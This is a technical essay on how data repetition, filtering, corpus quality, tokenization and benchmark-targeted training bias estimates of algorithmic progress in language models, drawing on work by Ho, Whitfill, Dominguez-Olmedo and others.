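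A strict filter leaves better text but less of it, so a developer with a large budget has to repeat it more often. Suppose a pool contains 1 trillion tokens, and a filter keeps the best 100 billion, each worth two average tokens. With R* = 15.4, the full pool and the filtered set compare as follows.

| Tokens processed | Passes through the filtered text | Effective data, filtered text | Effective data, whole pool |
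|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 4 | 745 billion | 400 billion |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 1.56 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 2.9 trillion | 29 | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| 8 trillion | 80 | 3.3 trillion | 6.6 trillion |

The filter nearly doubles the effective data at the smallest budget and halves it at the largest. In practice a developer would loosen the filter gradually instead of abandoning it, but the best setting still depends on the budget. If R* is smaller for large models, as Qin and colleagues find, the filter loses its advantage at a smaller budget.

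*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) shows such a reversal in models that learn to match images with captions. The experiments filter a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with a well-known method that keeps about 10% of them. When models were trained on 128 million samples, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5%. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the model had trained on each filtered pair more than 30 times, the unfiltered pool worked better.

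That turning point does not carry over to language models, because image-caption models learn by comparing pairs with one another, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of pairs. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* also argues that a single count of effective tokens can't describe a mixture of good and bad data, because repetition changes how fast the error falls. The table above is therefore a simplification. But if a filter leaves too little text, its compute multiplier still falls as the budget grows, and can drop below 1.

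### Training with little text and ample compute

Developers who run short of text can also change their methods to learn more from what they have. Kim and colleagues studied this with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. They first tried the usual approach, repeating the data and enlarging the model, but this soon led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

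Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step, which makes memorisation harder. The largest models needed about 30 times the standard amount, and the loss then kept falling as models grew. Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of these techniques.

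That figure compares the lowest losses the two recipes could reach with unlimited compute, which Kim and colleagues extrapolated from finite runs. Even in the finite runs, training one 300-million-parameter model for 16 epochs on 200 million tokens takes 5.8 × 10^18 FLOP, about 480 times as much as a compute-optimal run on the same text, and an ensemble multiplies that by the number of models. Distillation can reduce the compute needed to use the result. A single 300-million-parameter student kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight, but the developer still had to train the ensemble first.

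*q0* (2026) reports larger gains from many epochs and a weighted ensemble of models. It uses the Slowrun benchmark, which limits training to 100 million tokens but leaves compute almost unlimited. Data efficiency improved 12.9-fold measured by loss and 16-fold measured by average accuracy on other tasks.

Another way to get more training data from a corpus is to have a language model paraphrase it. Qin and colleagues compared this with repetition, using an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite documents as questions, tables and other formats. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing could add a larger amount of effective data than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, while repetition could add more for models above about 190 million. They extrapolated that paraphrasing would become ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

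The comparison favours paraphrasing because Qin and colleagues don't count the compute used to write the paraphrases. Writing them takes about 11 times as much compute as training a model with 50 million parameters on them once. The paraphrasing model had also learned from other text, so its output may contain knowledge not in the original corpus.

Artificial data generated without a language model did worse than repeated text. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, used up to 10% of a fixed compute budget to train on material such as sequences of nested brackets, which earlier studies had used to prepare models for language. Repeating 100 million tokens of ordinary text for the whole budget gave a lower loss than every artificial alternative. With extra compute, adding the artificial data helped when the text corpus was small, but the benefit had disappeared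 by 1 billion tokens of text.

Methods for limited data don't always need more compute. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested looped models in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. These models apply the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. In runs with ten epochs on 100 million tokens, looped models matched a standard model's best loss using 2.2 times less compute. Chen and colleagues attribute this to reduced overfitting. If so, developers with plenty of fresh text may not get the same reduction in compute.

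### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

Some of these studies report a data-efficiency multiplier, which answers a different question from a compute multiplier. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, calculate it as follows:

1. Train models with a reference method on different amounts of data, and fit a curve of loss against the amount.
2. Use the curve to find how much data the reference method would need to match the loss of the old method.
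3. Do the same for the new method, and divide its figure by the old one.

A data efficiency gain of 2 means that the old method would need twice as much data to match the new one. Kotha and Liang measured this gain for models that learn mostly from general web text and then specialise, for example in mathematics. They trained on 4 billion tokens in total, including only 4 million unique tokens from the target subject. Mixing general text back into the final stage improved data efficiency by a factor of up to 2.06 without increasing the total number of training steps.

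If more text on the subject were available, this would amount to a compute multiplier barely above 1, not 2, because the developer could double that text by adding 4 million tokens, which is 0.1% of the run. The gain matters when the target text is scarce, as with Basque, where the same technique raised a larger model's accuracy on a question-answering test by 2%.

The two multipliers can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer has 20 billion tokens and trains eight 1-billion-parameter models on them for four epochs each. Suppose also that the models' averaged predictions are as good as those of one such model trained for one epoch on 100 billion fresh tokens.

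| | Unique tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, fresh text | 100 billion | 6.0 × 10^20 |
| Eight models, repeated text | 20 billion | 3.84 × 10^21 |

The ensemble has a data-efficiency multiplier of 5 and a compute multiplier of 0.16. This is progress for a developer who can't get more text, and it comes entirely from methods because the corpus is the same. An estimate based on training compute would show a more than sixfold loss of efficiency.

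### The effect on estimates of progress

A historical estimate can also go wrong by using the wrong token count. Suppose two analysts study a model with 10 billion parameters and a corpus of 100 billion tokens. One enters the number of tokens processed as D in the scaling law, and the other enters the corpus size. Each compares the model's actual loss with the loss the law predicts for a single pass through that many tokens. The table shows the difference converted into compute, using R* = 15.4 and the re-estimated constants.

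| Passes | Apparent multiplier with tokens processed | Apparent multiplier with corpus size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 0.58 | 11 |

The second analyst would find up to an 11-fold gain in this example, even though neither the training methods nor the text improved. The first analyst's error is small for a few passes but grows with repetition. To avoid both errors, an analyst should calculate compute from the tokens processed and predict loss from the effective data. This requires knowing the number of epochs. Ho and colleagues separately checked how epochs affect their results.

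The correction for repeated data is minor for most large language models up to 2023, because developers usually trained them for a single epoch. It will matter more if compute keeps growing faster than text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while the amount of web text grows by only 3%.

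## How do changing corpora and test sets bias estimates based on perplexity?

A model's perplexity on a test text depends on its training compute and methods, how closely its corpus resembles the text, how its tokenizer splits the text and how researchers run the test. All of these changed over the past decade. When researchers estimate progress using only model size, amount of data and date, they attribute much of the effect of these changes to the passage of time. The best-known estimate of this kind, by Ho and colleagues, is a halving time of about eight months, with a latest confidence interval of about 2 to 21 months.

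### How the estimate works

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers, and 231 of the models had all the information they needed. They used perplexity on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which share the same test articles from Wikipedia, and on Penn Treebank, which consists of newspaper text. They ran 25 of the models themselves and took the other results from the papers. They used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate, and they left out distilled models.

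Their preferred formula is the scaling law with a time trend in each term:

L = A × e^(−α_year × t)/N^α_param + B × e^(−β_year × t)/D^β_data,

where t is the number of years since a reference date. A and B differ between the tests. The formula has no E, the loss of an ideal predictor, because the data could not determine it. The halving time follows in three steps:

1. One year shrinks the data term as much as multiplying the tokens by e^(β_year/β_data) would. Effective data, which here includes gains from methods, therefore doubles every (β_data/β_year) × ln 2 years.
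2. By the same reasoning, effective parameters double every (α_param/α_year) × ln 2 years.
3. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The time it takes to double is also the time in which the compute needed for a given loss halves.

As a simpler check, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched an older model's perplexity with less compute. The compute needed halved about every 12 months with Megatron-LM as the older model and every 17 months with ALiBi. This check avoids the formula, but it has the same problems with changing corpora and test sets.

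### Which confidence interval is current?

Three different intervals are in circulation for the same study.

| Source | Central estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the paper (2024) | Halving every 8 months | 5 to 14 months (95%) |
| Version presented at the NeurIPS conference (2024) | Halving every 8 months | 2 to 22 months (90%) |
| Recalculation reported by Epoch AI (2026) | 3-fold gain per year, or halving every 7.6 months | 1.5- to 64-fold per year, or about 2 to 21 months (95%) |

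Between the first two versions, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in their data and changed how they combined different versions of the formula, so that the interval better reflected how much their results differed. The preferred formula alone now gives a median of 6.1 months, down from 8.4. The revision also lowered their estimate of the compute saved by the Chinchilla reallocation to a factor of between 1.25 and 1.6. The third interval, which Epoch AI published in Anson Ho's 2026 article, uses updated data and is the one to cite. Parker Whitfill had also found a bug in the code, but fixing it changed the numbers little.

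Over nine years, a 3-fold yearly gain multiplies to about 20,000, while the ends of the interval, 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, give 38 and about 2 × 10^16. Ho and colleagues calculate a gain of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, but they caution that they never directly observe even a 10,000-fold saving between two models in their data.

### Most of the gain appears on the data side

The published coefficients seem to show that nearly all the progress came from data. The table lists the coefficients from both versions of the paper and the doubling times they imply.

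| | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| α_year | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| α_param | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| β_year | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| β_data | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Effective parameters | Double in 12 years | Fall by 1% a year |
| Effective data | Doubles in 9 months | Doubles in 7 months |

In the first version, effective data grows by 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 log units a year, and effective parameters grow by 0.06, so the data side accounts for 94% of the gain. In the later version, the data side accounts for slightly more than 100%.

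This is weak evidence that corpora improved, because a better optimizer can also reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

The split is also unreliable. In the first version, Ho and colleagues report 95% intervals of −0.058 to 0.032 for α_year and −0.002 to 0.080 for β_year. Both include zero, so neither trend is statistically significant on its own. When they refitted the formula to resampled data, a high value for one tended to come with a low value for the other, but the combined rate of progress was positive in about 95% of cases.

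Their tests of alternative formulas show the same thing. They left out each model in turn, predicted its loss from the rest, and averaged the squared errors. The best result for each type of formula was as follows:

| Where the formula allows progress | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Parameters and data, at separate rates | 0.0486 |
| Data only | 0.0487 |
| Parameters only | 0.0493 |
| Nowhere | 0.0631 |

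The predictions are much less accurate if the formula leaves out progress, but their accuracy hardly depends on whether the progress goes in the data term or the parameter term. The historical record is therefore much stronger evidence that efficiency improved than of where it improved. In his article for Epoch AI, Ho calls the split "pretty weak evidence" for the role of data. Small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters, while the total was much more stable.

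### How the year absorbs corpus quality

The underlying problem is omitted-variable bias, which arises when an analyst leaves out a factor that affects the result and is correlated with a factor in the formula. Here the omitted factor is corpus quality.

Suppose that each token in a corpus is worth q reference tokens, and that better methods raise the value of every token at a rate of m per year. Then

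ln D_eff = ln D + ln q + m × t.

The record contains D and t but not quality, q. If quality rises steadily, so that ln q = g × t, the last two terms combine into (m + g) × t, and the fit can estimate only the sum m + g.

Quality may also depend on the size of the corpus, because a developer who needs more text has to accept worse pages. If ln q = g × t + h × ln D, then

ln D_eff = (1 + h) × ln D + (m + g) × t,

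and the fit reports a yearly rate of (m + g)/(1 + h). When larger corpora have worse text, h is negative and the reported rate is higher than even the true combined rate.

Three hypothetical models with the same number of parameters illustrate both effects. Their developers all use the same methods.

| Model | Year | Tokens | Value of each token | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2019 | 10 billion | 1 | 10 billion |
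| B | 2021 | 10 billion | 2 | 20 billion |
| C | 2021 | 100 billion | 1 | 100 billion |

Models A and B were trained on the same number of tokens, so an analyst who doesn't know that B's corpus is better attributes B's lower loss to two years of progress. To express that progress in tokens, the analyst compares B with C to estimate how much extra tokens help. Model C has ten times as many tokens as B but only five times as much effective data, so extra tokens look less useful than they are. On that scale, the improvement from A to B looks like a 2.7-fold gain in data efficiency, although the corpus improved only 2-fold and the methods did not improve.

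Adding the missing factor to the formula can remove this bias if the data include that factor. Ho and colleagues did this for the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, by adding a term that lowers the loss by a fixed proportion if a model is a transformer. They estimated that the architecture reduces the compute needed by a factor of 9.6 at 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The data have no comparable variable for corpus quality. The estimate for the transformer may include some of the effect of corpus quality, because developers began training on large web corpora at around the time they adopted the architecture.

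### Changes in training text and testing

Ho and colleagues list several changes that could have biased their estimate and roughly estimate the size of most. They calculate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. The table uses that figure to convert each one-time change into years of apparent progress.

| Change | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent in years of progress | Likely bias in the estimate |
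|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Wikipedia and other selected sources to a web corpus | 32% lower on WikiText | 3.7 | Too fast, once this became common |
| Splitting text into parts of words instead of whole words | About 30% lower | 3.4 | Too fast, around the time of the first GPT models |
| Undoing formatting oddities in WikiText-103 before the test | About 10% lower | 1 | Too fast if the practice spread, otherwise noise |
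| Testing with less preceding text to save compute | Up to about 10% higher | 1 | Too slow |

Even small differences matter because the fitted formula implies that loss falls only as about the twentieth root of compute. A model whose measured loss is 1% too low therefore appears about 20% more compute-efficient than it is.

In a 2020 experiment by Gao and colleagues, adding Wikipedia and other selected sources to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, while keeping the amount of text fixed, lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. That drop is equivalent to 3.7 years of progress, or a nearly 50-fold saving in compute if the halving time is eight months. The general-purpose filters in controlled benchmark experiments reduced compute by only a factor of 2 to 3. Most of the WikiText gain probably comes from a closer match to the test text and would not carry over to other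 kinds of text.

The direction of this bias changed over time. Many early models trained only on the benchmark's own training set, which resembles the test set as closely as a corpus can without including it. Developers then switched to general web text, which could raise perplexity on Wikipedia articles and make progress look slower than it was. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 trained on web text without Wikipedia and did worse on WikiText than it otherwise would have. Later developers added Wikipedia to their corpora, which reversed this effect and made progress look faster than it was.

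Models that have trained on a benchmark's test articles can partly memorise them, which makes progress look too fast if such models are mostly recent. For the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues checked which models had trained on text from the benchmarks. About 85% had trained on the training set only, about 2% on neither the training set nor the test set, and the remaining 13% or so on both. When they kept only the models trained on the training set alone, the median halving time was 5.7 months instead of 6.1. Contamination therefore doesn't seem to drive the result, although the new interval of 1.7 to 12.6 months leaves room for a moderate effect in either direction.

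This check does not hold the corpus constant, because the 85% can include models that trained on the benchmark's text along with a lot of other data. A stricter version would keep only models trained exclusively on the benchmark's training set. Any progress among those models would have to come from methods, as in Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet experiments.

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how large the tokenizer's tokens are. Common tokenizers have vocabularies of about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103, but most models evaluated on the same test use similar vocabularies. When a term for vocabulary size was added, the median halving time changed only slightly, to 5.5 months, so this problem seems smaller in the dataset than the 30% figure suggests.

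**Context length.** A model predicts each token from the text before it, and newer models can use more of that text. Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. They did not control for context length. Whether this is a bias depends on what the estimate is for, since the ability to use long contexts is itself an improvement in methods. But a researcher who tests an old model with a longer context than its developers used may get a lower perplexity without retraining it.

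### Counting epochs

Ho and colleagues set D to the size of the corpus, so models that repeat their data look too efficient. This makes progress look too slow if early models repeated their data more than recent ones did, and too fast if recent models repeated more. Some papers in the dataset report 100 to 1,000 epochs, so counting every pass over the data would multiply D by that much for their models.

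They repeated the analysis with two other definitions. One counts all the tokens a model processed, and the other gives repeated tokens less weight, following Muennighoff and colleagues. The number of epochs was unknown for many models, so the researchers either dropped those models or assumed a single epoch. The table gives the median halving time in months, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Definition of D | Unknown epochs | First version | NeurIPS version |
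|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus size | Not needed | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens processed | Dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens processed | Counted as one | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Repeats count for less | Dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Repeats count for less | Counted as one | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

A negative halving time means that the compute needed went up, so the NeurIPS result in the third row is not statistically significant. Corrections to the data also cut that row's median from 9.1 months to 1.7, which shows how fragile the analysis is. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of counting all processed tokens equally. With less weight on repeated tokens, the medians in the corrected data range from 3.4 to 5.8 months. Some of the difference between the rows comes from a change in the sample,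 because around 100 models with unknown epoch counts were dropped.

### Are the changes too small to matter?

Ho and colleagues reply that a yearly fall of 10% in perplexity is too large for changes in testing to explain, because testing practices would have had to become more favourable by that much every year from 2012 to 2023. This is a good answer to concerns about formatting or how much preceding text a test provides, because each of these accounts for about a year of progress at most, and some push the estimate in the opposite direction.

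The argument about testing practices is less convincing for the two largest changes, adding Wikipedia and splitting words. At 10% a year, perplexity falls by 69% over eleven years. If every late model had both advantages and no early model had either, the two changes would together account for about two thirds of that fall on a log scale. The real share must be much smaller, because most of the models had trained on benchmark text and vocabularies were similar within each test. But the argument doesn't cover adding Wikipedia, because that is a change in the corpus.

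### Why one test text isn't enough

If better corpora lowered loss on every kind of text by the same amount, WikiText would do as well as any other test. To find out whether they do, researchers compare a model's losses on two texts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proposed a formula for this relationship in 2024:

L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

L_x and L_y are a model's losses on texts x and y, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that any model trained on the same corpus could reach on those texts. K and κ are fitted constants. Training the model for longer or making it larger moves it along the curve towards lower losses on both texts.

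Brandfonbrener and colleagues had tested the formula with only one architecture and training recipe. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved copies of models at different points in training. They trained models of about 420 million parameters with two very different architectures, Llama, which is a transformer, and Mamba, which is not, and added published models by other developers. They measured loss on samples from five general corpora and on the correct answers to questions from nine benchmarks. They changed one part of the recipe at a time to see whether the new models stayed on the old curve.

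Changing the corpus moved the models to a clearly different curve. Even removing duplicates from one corpus, The Pile, shifted the curve slightly. Changing the tokenizer or architecture made little difference, and changing model size, context length or optimizer settings made almost none. One group of published models fit this pattern less well. They differed noticeably from the researchers' own models with the same corpus and architecture, possibly because they handled embeddings differently.

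These results suggest that perplexity on a single text is a fairer measure of improvements in methods than of improvements in data. A better optimizer helps a model reach a given loss with less compute, and if it lowers loss on WikiText, it will also lower loss on other texts by a predictable amount. A better corpus can change how losses on different texts relate to each other. For example, two models might have equal losses on WikiText while one is much better at predicting the answers to science questions because its corpus contained more textbooks.

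Perplexity-based estimates can miss data gains as well as exaggerate them. Adding Wikipedia to a corpus lowers WikiText perplexity by more than it improves the model in general, while selecting educational pages may improve the model by more than it lowers WikiText perplexity. The experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues cannot show which effect was larger historically. They relate losses to one another rather than to compute, so they don't provide a compute multiplier for any corpus.

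### Selection bias

The formula used by Ho and colleagues also assumes that all models published on the same date are equally efficient for their size. In his article for Epoch AI, Ho calls this "clearly false", because some developers have better algorithms and data than others. Whitfill examines the consequences in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). If the developers who use the most data also differ in the quality of their algorithms, the fit misestimates β_data, the value of extra data. The rate of progress is β_year divided by β_data, so this error also changes the estimated rate.

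The bias can go in either direction. Whitfill suggests that firms with the largest datasets also tend to have the best algorithms, because firms that are good at data engineering tend to be good at algorithms too. The fit would then attribute gains from better algorithms to the extra data, so β_data would be too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. The algebra is the same as for corpus quality, with a positive h.

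The historical fit, however, gives an exponent for tokens of about 0.04, a ninth of the 0.366 that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated from experiments with a fixed algorithm, where this kind of selection cannot occur. From a similar comparison, Whitfill derives a first estimate that algorithmic progress is overstated about ninefold. The halving time would then be six years instead of eight months, and the yearly gain about 13%. Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

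The factor of nine is probably too high for large models because the two exponents measure different things. The experimental exponent applies only to the part of the loss above E, while the main historical formula has no E, so its exponent applies to the whole loss. The next table shows what exponent a formula without E would need to match the benefit of doubling the tokens in Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the law, assuming the data term makes up half of the loss.

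| Parameters | Tokens | Exponent needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 million | 0.35 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.09 |
| 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.04 |

The historical value is about a ninth of what it should be for the first model, half for the second and about right for the third, which is the size of GPT-3. Ho and colleagues also note that their curve has a slope similar to those from experiments for budgets from about 10^18 or 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. When they added E to their formula, the fit put it near zero and the exponents barely changed, so the historical data can't settle the matter. Selection could still bias the estimate by a large factor, and a single correction for all model sizes would not remove that bias.

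### Which remedies work?

The tokenizer problem is the easiest to solve. Researchers who train new models can use the same tokenizer for all of them. For existing models, they can report bits per byte, which divides the total loss on a text by the text's length in bytes instead of its number of tokens:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens)/(ln 2 × number of bytes).

Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200. A model using the first has a loss of 2.8 nats per token, and a model using the second has a loss of 3.5. Their perplexities are 16 and 33, a gap that would take more than six years to close if perplexity fell 10% a year. But both models have a total loss of 700 nats, or 1.01 bits per byte, so they predict the text equally well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues use bits per byte for this reason, though it doesn't correct for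 differences in context length or corpus.

Testing on several kinds of text helps researchers tell whether a new corpus is better in general or only more similar to the test set. If it lowers loss on Wikipedia but not on news, fiction or computer code, it is probably just more similar to Wikipedia than the old corpus was. The average gain still depends on which kinds of text researchers include and how they weight them, so they should also report the result for each kind.

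New text prevents contamination if it was written after the training corpora of all the models in the comparison were collected. Researchers also have to check that it does not copy older material. But new text can still favour recent models, because their training data covers more current events and new vocabulary. Old text that has never been online avoids this bias, although it is harder to find in large amounts.

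None of these measures separates data from methods, because improvements in either can still raise scores on a fair test. To separate them, the record would also have to identify each model's corpus, so that the fit could estimate an effect for each corpus. This works only if developers trained models on the same corpus in different years. If every new recipe came with a new corpus, the fit would again be unable to distinguish the effect of the corpus from that of the year.

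## How do benchmark-targeted data and annealing inflate efficiency estimates?

Estimates based on benchmark scores show faster software progress than estimates based on perplexity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at 16- to 60-fold, while Ho and colleagues found about 3-fold using perplexity. The two benchmark estimates should be somewhat higher because they cover later models and include some gains from post-training. But developers also train models on material that resembles the tests, often in the last few percent of a run, and a little of this material can raise a score by many points. A multiplier calculated from that score is correct for the test but may be much too high for other uses of the model.

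### From perplexity to benchmark scores

Question-and-answer benchmarks avoid several problems with perplexity. An answer is right or wrong however the tokenizer splits it, and outsiders can test a company's model without seeing its token probabilities. Some recent improvements, such as training models to reason before they answer, are meant to produce better answers and may not help models predict Wikipedia articles.

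The main drawback is that each benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and so would much better models, while today's best models get nearly everything right on older tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

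where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. Because many models took several of the tests, the fit can place all the models on one scale, even those with no test in common. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on this scale is about 0.56.

The next step relates capability to training compute C with the formula

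capability = k × ln C + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is everything else that makes a model better. The calculation of the yearly gain has three steps:

1. Estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe. Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families give an average of 0.168.
2. Use this k to calculate b for every model. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year.
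3. Convert the rise into compute. The yearly multiplier is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Better methods, better data, and training that helps only with the tests all raise b. The main estimate excludes models that public information identifies as distilled. Including them gives an estimate of about 5-fold a year.

Aaron Scher used a simpler method for the estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI. He took models from 2023 to 2025 and measured their capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through their compute over time. On the median line, compute falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards the lines he trusted more gives a 57-fold fall,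 which he rounds to 60.

Compute falls 2-fold a year on the line for models scoring at least 50, but 30,000-fold a year on the line for models scoring at least 45. The line for 45 starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute. That drop doesn't reflect a week's improvement in training recipes. The line is still very steep without Grok 3. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

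Scher keeps distilled models in his data and argues that excluding them is unprincipled. He wants to know how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability, and they can normally learn from existing models. Including distilled models is reasonable for that question, but it means his estimate does not describe progress at the frontier.

Anson Ho's article for Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was released in 2025 and took about as much compute to train but does much better on MMLU. The relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models implies that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year, or between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold over five years. The comparison avoids the problem of matching models trained with different amounts of compute, but only gpt-oss-20b could have been prepared for MMLU. The test came out a few months after GPT-3, and by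 2025 it had been one of the best known in the field for years.

### How a few points become a large multiplier

Suppose a model trained with the old recipe and 10^23 FLOP scores 60% on a benchmark, and one trained with a new recipe and the same compute scores 67%. The new recipe's multiplier is how many times more compute the old recipe would need to gain those 7 points. If the old recipe's score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute, a gain of g points corresponds to a multiplier of 10^(g/s).

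| Gain at equal compute | Old score rises 20 points per tenfold increase | 10 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 7 points | 2.2 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 10 points | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |

The same 7 points can therefore mean saving about half the compute or 96% of it. The flatter the curve, the more a little benchmark-targeted data inflates the multiplier. Curves are often flat where models have just begun to beat guessing, and near the top, where the remaining questions are very hard or have wrong answer keys.

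Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem but does not remove it. With k at 0.168, a capability gain of 0.30 a year corresponds to a 6-fold annual compute saving. If benchmark-targeted training supplied a third of that gain, the saving from the rest would be 3.3-fold. Over five years, the difference between the two rates compounds to a factor of about 20.

The value of k is uncertain. It is 0.20 for Llama 2, which gives a 4-fold yearly saving, but only 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which gives a 20-fold saving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats the Llama 3.1 result with suspicion but doesn't explain it. Benchmark-targeted data could be part of the reason. If it helps small models more than large ones, it narrows the gap between them, so compute seems to matter less and k comes out too low. Targeted data would then inflate the estimated saving in two ways, by raising b and by lowering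 k.

### Copies, practice and skill

A new corpus can raise a benchmark score in three ways, which call for different corrections:

- **Contamination.** The corpus contains the test questions or near copies of them, and the model remembers the answers.
- **Training on the test task.** The corpus contains other questions of the same type, and the model gets used to the format. A model may know some chemistry and still do badly on a multiple-choice test because it tends to pick answer A.
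- **Learning the skill.** The corpus teaches the model chemistry, and it can use this knowledge in a conversation as well as in a test.

Only the first breaks the rules of testing. Developers can look for it by comparing the training data with the tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical passages, near duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This kind of check can catch a reworded test question, but it is not meant to remove every exercise of the same general type, so a corpus can pass it and still prepare a model very well for the test.

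The Phi models show how hard it is to separate the three. Microsoft began releasing these small models in 2023 and trained them largely on synthetic text in the style of textbooks and exercises. They matched much larger models on several benchmarks. Ho accepts the series as a good example of synthetic data cutting the compute needed for a given capability, but sceptics suspected that the exercises were too close to the test questions.

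The three explanations of Phi's scores predict different results on new questions. If the models had memorised answers, they would do worse on new questions of the same kind. If they had mainly practised the format, they would do well on those questions but worse when the same knowledge was tested in another format. If they had learned the skill, they would do well on both. The original scores fit all three explanations, and outsiders could not inspect the training text because Microsoft did not publish it. Phi is therefore good evidence that carefully written text can raise test scores with little training compute, but weak evidence for any general compute multiplier.

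### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested for the effect of training on benchmark-related data without seeing the models' original training data. They fine-tuned every model on the same large amount of task-relevant data, then checked whether newer models still scored higher.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" divides 56 base models (pretrained but not yet turned into chatbots), with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that time, developers began to describe practices that amount to training on the test task. Qwen's developers added instructions with answers to the pretraining text, StableLM 2's rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering, and Gemma's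 and Llama 3's chose their data mixtures by testing the effect on benchmarks.

To compare models at equal compute, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new,

where r is the score from guessing, c is the level of compute at which models start to beat guessing, and "new" is 1 for the later models and 0 for the others. The lead of the newer models is θ. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems at primary-school level.

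They then trained all 56 models three times through the same examples. For MMLU, these were about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests (30 million tokens). For GSM8K, they were about 600,000 mathematics problems (200 million tokens). Even the larger set adds only about 0.03% to the training compute of a model with 7 billion parameters that had trained on 2 trillion tokens.

The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and some that had been guessing gained more than 10 points. The remaining lead of the newer models was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark. To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained only some of the older models on the task, which gave them a lead over the other older models much like the newer models' original lead. When both groups were trained on the examples, that lead disappeared too.

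Changing the question format gave further evidence. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists four options and the model outputs one. In a cloze test, the prompt leaves out the options, and the tester checks which one the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

| Benchmark and format | Lead of newer models at equal compute | After common training |
|---|---|---|
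| MMLU, multiple choice | 7 points | Small, not significant |
| MMLU, cloze | Small, not significant | Not reported |
| ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, cloze | Small, not significant | Not reported |
| ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, multiple choice | Large, similar to MMLU | No significant lead |
| GSM8K, written answer | 19 points | Small, not significant |

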